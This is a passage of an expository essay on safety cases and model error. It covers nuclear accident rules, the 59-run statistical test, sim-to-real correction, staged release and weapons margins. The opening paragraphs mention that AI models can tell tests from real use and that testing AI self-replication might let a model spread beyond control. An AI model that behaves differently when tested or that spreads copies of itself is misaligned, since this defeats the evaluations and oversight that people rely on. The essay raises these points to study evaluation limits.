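The verdict on deception is fairly stable, but the verdict on situational awareness reverses. The rules for combining ratings are also debatable. A study with reasonable construct and content validity can receive a "highly" rating even if its external validity is doubtful. Yet external validity is arguably the most important of the three for a claim about deployed systems. The raters had access to AI-written criticisms of the studies, so their scores may not have been fully independent. Because Uuk and colleagues preferred influential studies, striking positive results are probably over-represented.

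Uuk and colleagues' evidence covers AI models only up to mid-2025. Their verdict on situational awareness is probably the most outdated, since AI models in 2026 can often distinguish tests from real use, which is one part of situational awareness. The researchers describe their results as a baseline for monitoring and expect the verdicts to change.

More recent studies may still have low external validity. Uuk and colleagues argue that researchers may be unable to achieve it responsibly for the most dangerous properties. A fully realistic test of whether an AI model can spread copies of itself would have to let it try on the open internet, where the researchers might not be able to stop it. Weak evidence about such an ability may therefore reflect the limits of safe experiments and does not show that the ability is absent. A regulator that required a fully realistic demonstration before acting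 might not get one until a real incident occurred.

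## What to do when a gap remains

Engineers often have to decide while they know or suspect that their model is wrong. A car maker whose simulation may be five metres too optimistic can leave a larger margin, correct the simulation with track results, compare it with another model, claim less, or sell a few cars first and watch what happens. Each of these can work, but each depends on an assumption that may be false.

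### Pessimistic rules

In a loss-of-coolant accident, a pipe breaks and water escapes from a nuclear reactor. Emergency systems then have to cool the core before the metal tubes around the fuel exceed the US limit of 2,200°F (1,204°C). Under rules from 1974, known as Appendix K, companies calculate the temperature of the tubes with fixed pessimistic assumptions, such as that the fuel gives off 20% more heat after shutdown than a 1971 standard predicts. The rules also prescribe the equation for the reaction between hot metal and steam.

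*Proposed Revision of Appendix K to Title 10 Part 50* (Callan, 1998) explains that the rules were meant to provide large margins. A regulator can easily check whether a company followed them, and a single run of the computer code is often enough. But margins cost money. According to *Final Rule* (Travers, 2000), companies also had to assume that the reactor was running at 2% above its licensed power, which is 20 megawatts for a 1,000-megawatt reactor. The NRC, the US nuclear regulator, proposed relaxing this rule so that plants could produce slightly more power.

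*Basis of Best-Estimate Plus Uncertainties (BEPU) Methodologies in Deterministic Safety Analysis* (Mendizábal Sanz, 2024), a book from Spain's nuclear regulator, describes the result of such a pessimistic calculation as a very high but unknown percentile of what could happen. The result may not be the worst case, because setting every input of a strongly nonlinear model to its worst value does not always give the worst output.

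Fixed rules are also pessimistic only about what their writers thought of. In slides for the NRC's *Meeting with Stakeholders Regarding Potential Changes to 50.46 Criteria* (2002), staff listed three processes that Appendix K did not specifically address and that make the accident worse:

- Hot metal can boil the water in the downcomer, the channel through which cooling water reaches the bottom of the core. Less water then pushes into the core.
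- Steam can sweep emergency cooling water out through the break.
- Broken fuel can drop into a swollen part of its tube and concentrate the heat there.

The staff wanted to replace the old heat assumption, which was 10 to 20% higher than a more modern one. They also recommended that any company using the new option account for the three processes and show that its results were still conservative overall. This was wise, because the overstated heat may have been compensating for the missing processes. Before engineers remove a margin that looks excessive, they need to know whether it compensates for something the model leaves out.

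### The 59-run rule

Since the late 1980s, US companies have also been allowed to use a realistic model and calculate its uncertainty. Analysts give each uncertain input a probability distribution, draw a random value from each distribution, run the model, and repeat. They usually aim to show with 95% confidence that at least 95% of possible results are below the limit.

This takes surprisingly few runs. Let *T* be the temperature that 95% of the code's possible results stay below. One random run has a 95% chance of staying below *T*, so *n* independent runs have a chance of $0.95^n$ of all staying below it. Otherwise the highest result exceeds *T*, which happens with probability

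$$1 - 0.95^n.$$

For 58 runs this is 0.949, and for 59 runs it is 0.952. So if the highest of 59 results is below 2,200°F, the analyst can be 95% confident that *T* is too. The argument works for any continuous distribution of results and any number of uncertain inputs. The statistician Samuel Wilks published the method behind it in 1941, and the German company GRS later introduced it to nuclear safety.

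The highest of 59 results is usually well above *T*. *Evaluation of Wilks’ One-sided Non-parametric Formula Against Analytical Parametric Methods* (Hallee and Metzroth, 2017) tried the rule on a standard normal distribution, whose 95th percentile is 1.645, and got an estimate of 2.313, about 41% too high. Analysts who can do more runs can use the second-highest of 93 results or the third-highest of 124, which give the same confidence and are usually closer to *T*.

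Analysts have to choose the number of runs beforehand. If *T* is exactly at the limit, a set of 59 runs has a 4.8% chance of passing. An analyst who tries up to three new sets and reports the first that passes has a 14% chance of reporting a pass.

A more basic limitation is that the 59 runs bound the code's output, not the temperature in the plant. If the code leaves out boiling in the downcomer, so does every run. Mendizábal Sanz writes the true value as the code's result plus a model error, the same discrepancy that Kennedy and O'Hagan added to their calibration equation. Suppose the highest result is 2,050°F, but comparisons with test rigs show that the code can be 200°F too low. The plant could then reach 2,250°F, even though the code passed the 59-run test. Analysts have to add the model error to the result or include it as another random input, and they need measurements to estimate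 it.

*Towards Certified Sim-to-Real Transfer via Stochastic Simulation-Gap Functions* (2026) estimates a statistical limit on the error of a control system's simulator for each state and command, so that the guarantee accounts for that error.

*Domain-Aware Conformal Prediction for Trustworthy Spacecraft Pose Estimation under Sim-to-Real Shift* (2026) explains what can happen when a guarantee doesn't account for the gap. A spacecraft may use camera images to estimate another craft's position and orientation, and engineers may want to guarantee that the true answer lies within a stated region, say, 95% of the time. They have reliable answers only for synthetic images, so they use those to set the region's size. The software makes larger errors on real images, so the region is too small, but nothing in the output shows that the guarantee has failed.

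### Conservatism without evidence

The safety argument for the Opalinus Clay waste repository claimed that its treatment of uncertainty was conservative but gave no evidence for this. Such a gap is easy to miss. Greenwell and colleagues report that both reviewers found this argument the most compelling of the three they reviewed.

Calling an assumption conservative means claiming that it overstates the risk, and it may not be obvious whether it does. For example, a model that assumes fast groundwater flow predicts that radioactive material will reach the surface sooner, but also that it will be more diluted. The assumption is conservative only if the first effect is larger. Engineers could calculate the dose for slow, medium and fast flow to show which is worst. They would also need evidence that the real flow lies within that range.

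Pessimistic numbers also don't account for a scenario that nobody calculates. An expert panel had chosen the repository's scenarios, and Greenwell and colleagues wanted the argument to include some of the rejected ones and the reasons for rejecting them. The argument also relied on the assumption that people who might disturb the site in the future would have roughly today's technology. Greenwell and colleagues admit that this assumption is hard to avoid, but it is a large one over ten million years, and no safety factor in the geological model covers it.

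### Correcting a simulation with paired runs

Engineers who can run some tests both in simulation and in reality can estimate the simulation's average error and correct for it. Let $s$ be 1 if a simulated run fails and 0 if it succeeds, and let $r$ be the same for a real run. With *N* simulated runs and *n* further runs done both ways, the corrected failure rate is

$$\hat{p} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} s_j + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(r_i - s_i).$$

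Suppose 2.0% of 10,000 simulated runs fail. Of 200 runs done both in simulation and in reality, 4 fail in simulation and 7 in reality. The average difference is 3/200, or 1.5 percentage points. Adding this to the simulated rate gives a corrected failure rate of 3.5%.

The 200 real runs alone also give 3.5%, so the simulation is useful here only if it makes the estimate more precise. That depends on whether the same runs fail. If only 2 failures coincide, 5 runs fail only in reality and 2 only in simulation. The standard error of the correction is then

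$$\sqrt{\frac{7/200 - 0.015^2}{200}} \approx 1.3 \text{ percentage points.}$$

The real runs alone also have a standard error of 1.3 points, so the 10,000 simulations add no precision. If all 4 simulated failures match real ones, the simulated and real results differ in only 3 runs, and the standard error falls to about 0.9 points. Getting the same precision without a simulation would take roughly 450 real runs. Both simulations have the same failure rate, so comparing averages would not show which one is useful.

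These standard errors are rough because they depend on so few failures. In the better case, the usual formula gives a 95% interval of about 1.8% to 5.2%. But an exact interval for something that happened in 3 of 200 runs goes up to 4.3%, so the real failure rate could be above 6%. The formula is even worse when nothing fails in any of the 200 pairs. The correction and its standard error are then both zero, although the real system could still have an extra failure in up to 1.5% of runs.

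Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Sim2Val*, give the simulation a weight that depends on how well it predicts individual real results. With the best weight, the variance of the estimate is

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{n}\left(1 - \frac{k}{k+n}\,\rho^2\right),$$

where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the real results, *k* is the number of runs done only in simulation, and $\rho$ is the correlation between simulated and real results. Even with unlimited simulations, a correlation of 0.3 reduces the variance by only 9%, while a correlation of 0.7 reduces it by 49%. A better simulator is therefore often worth more than more runs of the same one.

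Researchers have tried this on robots. Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, tested programs that control a robot arm as it picks up objects and puts them down. They scored each attempt from 0 to 1 and compared 60 paired evaluations with the same number of real ones alone:

| Program and starting positions | Correlation between simulation and reality | Real trials saved |
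|---|---|---|
| Program trained on one object | 0.72 | Over 25% |
| General program, four positions | 0.59 | Over 20% |
| General program, without the hardest position | −0.05 | None |

Removing one starting position made the simulation useless, because the robot did well from the other three and the simulation could not predict the small differences that remained.

Pairing also has practical problems. The same robot can succeed once and fail the next time from what looks like the same position, so Badithela and colleagues averaged many simulated attempts for each real one. They also lacked simulated copies of thousands of real objects, so they took the extra simulated objects from an online library. The correction assumes that both sets of objects come from the same population. If the library objects are easier to pick up, the result will be too optimistic.

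*X4Val* (Luo, Watson and colleagues, 2026) does not need pairs. It trains a program to predict real results from simulations, older versions of the system and tests in other places, then corrects the predictions with real runs kept out of the training. This reduced the variance of the estimate by up to 38.4% in driving and robot tests. The estimate is right on average even if the predictions are poor, but only if the real runs come from the conditions in which people will use the system.

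*Betting for Sim-to-Real Performance Certificates* (Chen and Weng, 2026) uses simulations to guide the analysis without counting them as evidence. For each possible failure rate, such as 10%, an imaginary gambler starts with $1 and bets against that rate before each real test. If the rate is correct, the gambler can't expect to profit and has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching $20. If the gambler reaches $20, the analyst rules out that rate. The rates that remain form a 95% confidence interval. The simulations only help the gambler choose the bets, so bad simulations widen the interval but don't invalidate it. In the paper's experiments, the intervals were about 52% narrower than those from existing methods, and about 32% narrower with at most 30 real tests.

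All these methods estimate averages. A safety case also has to deal with rare and severe failures, and a few hundred paired runs will usually contain none of them.

### Models that share a mistake

Engineers can also build a second model and see whether it agrees with the first. Suppose each model misses 10% of dangerous situations. If their misses are independent, both models miss the same situation only 1% of the time. But if half of each model's misses come from an assumption they share, that rises to about 5.3%.

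Shared assumptions are common, because engineers use the same textbooks, measurements and software. According to the NRC slides, for example, the Appendix K models for pressurised water reactors left out boiling in the downcomer, although all three reactor vendors had designs in which it could happen. If the vendors had compared their models, the agreement would have given them false confidence.

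Using separate teams doesn't ensure that their programs fail independently. In a 1986 experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson, students at two universities wrote 27 versions of a program from the same specification without working together. The versions failed on the same inputs much more often than they would have if their faults were independent. Different people make mistakes in the same difficult parts of a problem.

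Disagreement is more informative than agreement because it shows that at least one of the models is wrong. When tests of Hubble's mirror disagreed, the ones that showed a flaw were correct. To make agreement stronger evidence, engineers should choose methods that are likely to fail for different reasons. A track test and a second simulation could both support a claim about braking, but only the track test includes effects that nobody programmed. Chen and Weng give more weight to the simulators that best predict real results, so the number of simulators that agree matters less.

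### A narrower claim

If a car maker has checked its simulation only on dry roads at up to 80 km/h, it can claim only that its automatic braking works under those conditions. This closes the gap honestly, provided that the car itself is restricted in the same way as the safety case.

Nuclear plant licences limit quantities such as temperature and pressure, and operators have to stay within the limits that the safety analysis assumed. Mendizábal Sanz explains that the analysis has to show that all permitted operation is safe, not just usual operation. If operators normally keep a temperature at 290°C but may let it rise to 300°C, the analysis has to take 300°C into account.

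Restrictions are harder to enforce when the system has to recognise its own operating conditions. Suppose 10% of trips include wet roads, and the car's road sensor fails to detect them in 5% of those trips. The braking system will operate outside the conditions its safety claim covers in 0.5% of all trips. A runtime monitor can help with conditions it can measure, but the car maker also needs evidence about the monitor's errors.

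Nobody can exclude a condition that they haven't thought of. To limit its claim about pilots to cases without several cockpit alerts at once, Boeing would have had to know that such alerts were a problem. Some systems are also useful mainly because people can use them for almost anything. A developer can limit an AI model to short tasks or deny it access to bank accounts, but if it allowed only the requests in its tests, few people would want the product.

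### Staged release

A developer can also release a system to a few users, watch it, and release it more widely if nothing goes wrong. Suppose the car maker sells 1,000 cars, and they drive 10 million kilometres without a braking failure. If failures are independent, the company can be 95% confident that they happen no more than once in 3.3 million kilometres on average. This estimate comes from observed driving, so it doesn't depend on the simulation being accurate.

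Starting small also limits the damage. If the brakes fail once in 100,000 kilometres, 1,000 cars that each drive 10,000 kilometres will have about 100 failures, and 100,000 cars would have about 10,000. In both cases the company could stop much earlier, but only if it hears about the failures quickly.

*Probably Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer with Lifetime Validity* (2026) combines this approach with a margin. A new control program has to meet a stricter limit in simulation than in reality, and then pass a statistical test on data from real operation. The closer its real results are to the real limit, the more data the test needs. As a rule of thumb in statistics, halving the distance below the limit quadruples the data needed. An overoptimistic simulation uses up part of the margin, so the test takes longer.

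When a system is released in stages, the early users are a kind of model of the later ones. A thousand cars in a warm, dry city provide little evidence about driving in snow. The developer must also be able to reverse the release. A company can withdraw a chatbot from its website, but it can't recall an AI model that people have already downloaded.

Staged release means waiting for failures, which is reasonable for a parking assistant but unacceptable when the first failure could be a catastrophe, as with a dam above a city. Staged release also doesn't work when failures go unnoticed. *Complexity for complexity* (Ale and Slater, 2023) notes that failures of safety barriers are hard to detect in complex systems because they don't always cause an obvious problem straight away.

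Suppose a plant has three independent barriers, each of which fails once in 100 times when it is needed, so all three fail together once in a million times. If one barrier has been broken for months, the risk is 100 times higher. Managers who count only accidents are unlikely to notice, because 9,999 out of 10,000 dangerous events will still end without an accident.

The obvious remedy is to test each barrier separately and investigate small deviations before they cause harm. Ale and Slater recommend monitoring such deviations but warn that people tend to dismiss them when nothing bad has happened yet. The same problem will affect the monitoring required by the UN rules for driverless vehicles, since most near misses leave no damage to report.

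Other harms appear too slowly for staged release to catch. A leak from the Opalinus Clay repository might not reach the surface for thousands of years, too late for anyone to stop the project.

### Nuclear weapons without full tests

Nuclear weapons have both problems. A weapon that no longer works looks the same in storage as one that does, and the only complete test of a weapon is to explode it. The United States stopped nuclear testing in 1992, after more than a thousand tests. Its weapons laboratories then had to assess ageing weapons with old test data, computer models and experiments that stop short of a nuclear explosion.

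Since the early 2000s they have used a method called quantification of margins and uncertainties. For each critical part of the weapon's operation, the scientists estimate the margin *M*, which is the distance between the expected performance and the point of failure. They divide it by the uncertainty *U* of that estimate. For example, the first stage of a weapon has to release enough energy to set off the second. If it should release 10 units, needs at least 7, and the uncertainty is 2 units, then

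$$\frac{M}{U} = \frac{10 - 7}{2} = 1.5.$$

A ratio above 1 means the margin is larger than the uncertainty. The braking simulation predicted 38 metres against a limit of 42 but could be 5.1 metres too optimistic, so its ratio is 4/5.1, or 0.78.

Scientists using the method have to list the critical quantities and show where the margin is small, which helps them decide what to study next. The ratio of margin to *U* is much less useful as a measure of reliability. If *U* is two standard deviations of a normally distributed error, a ratio of 1.5 means that about one weapon in 740 fails. If *U* is one standard deviation, the same ratio means that about one in 15 fails. In 2006 the US Government Accountability Office criticised the laboratories for understanding and applying the method differently.

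A more serious objection is that *U* includes only the uncertainties someone has thought of and estimated. The estimate of the point of failure also comes partly from models that scientists have adjusted to match the old tests. If those models leave out some effect of ageing, both *M* and *U* can be wrong while the ratio still looks adequate.

The best defence of the method is that the weapons are close to designs that the laboratories exploded in tests. This is a reason to change the weapons as little as possible, because each replacement part or new manufacturing process takes them further from the tested designs. The scientists then have to rely more on the models to show that the difference does not matter.
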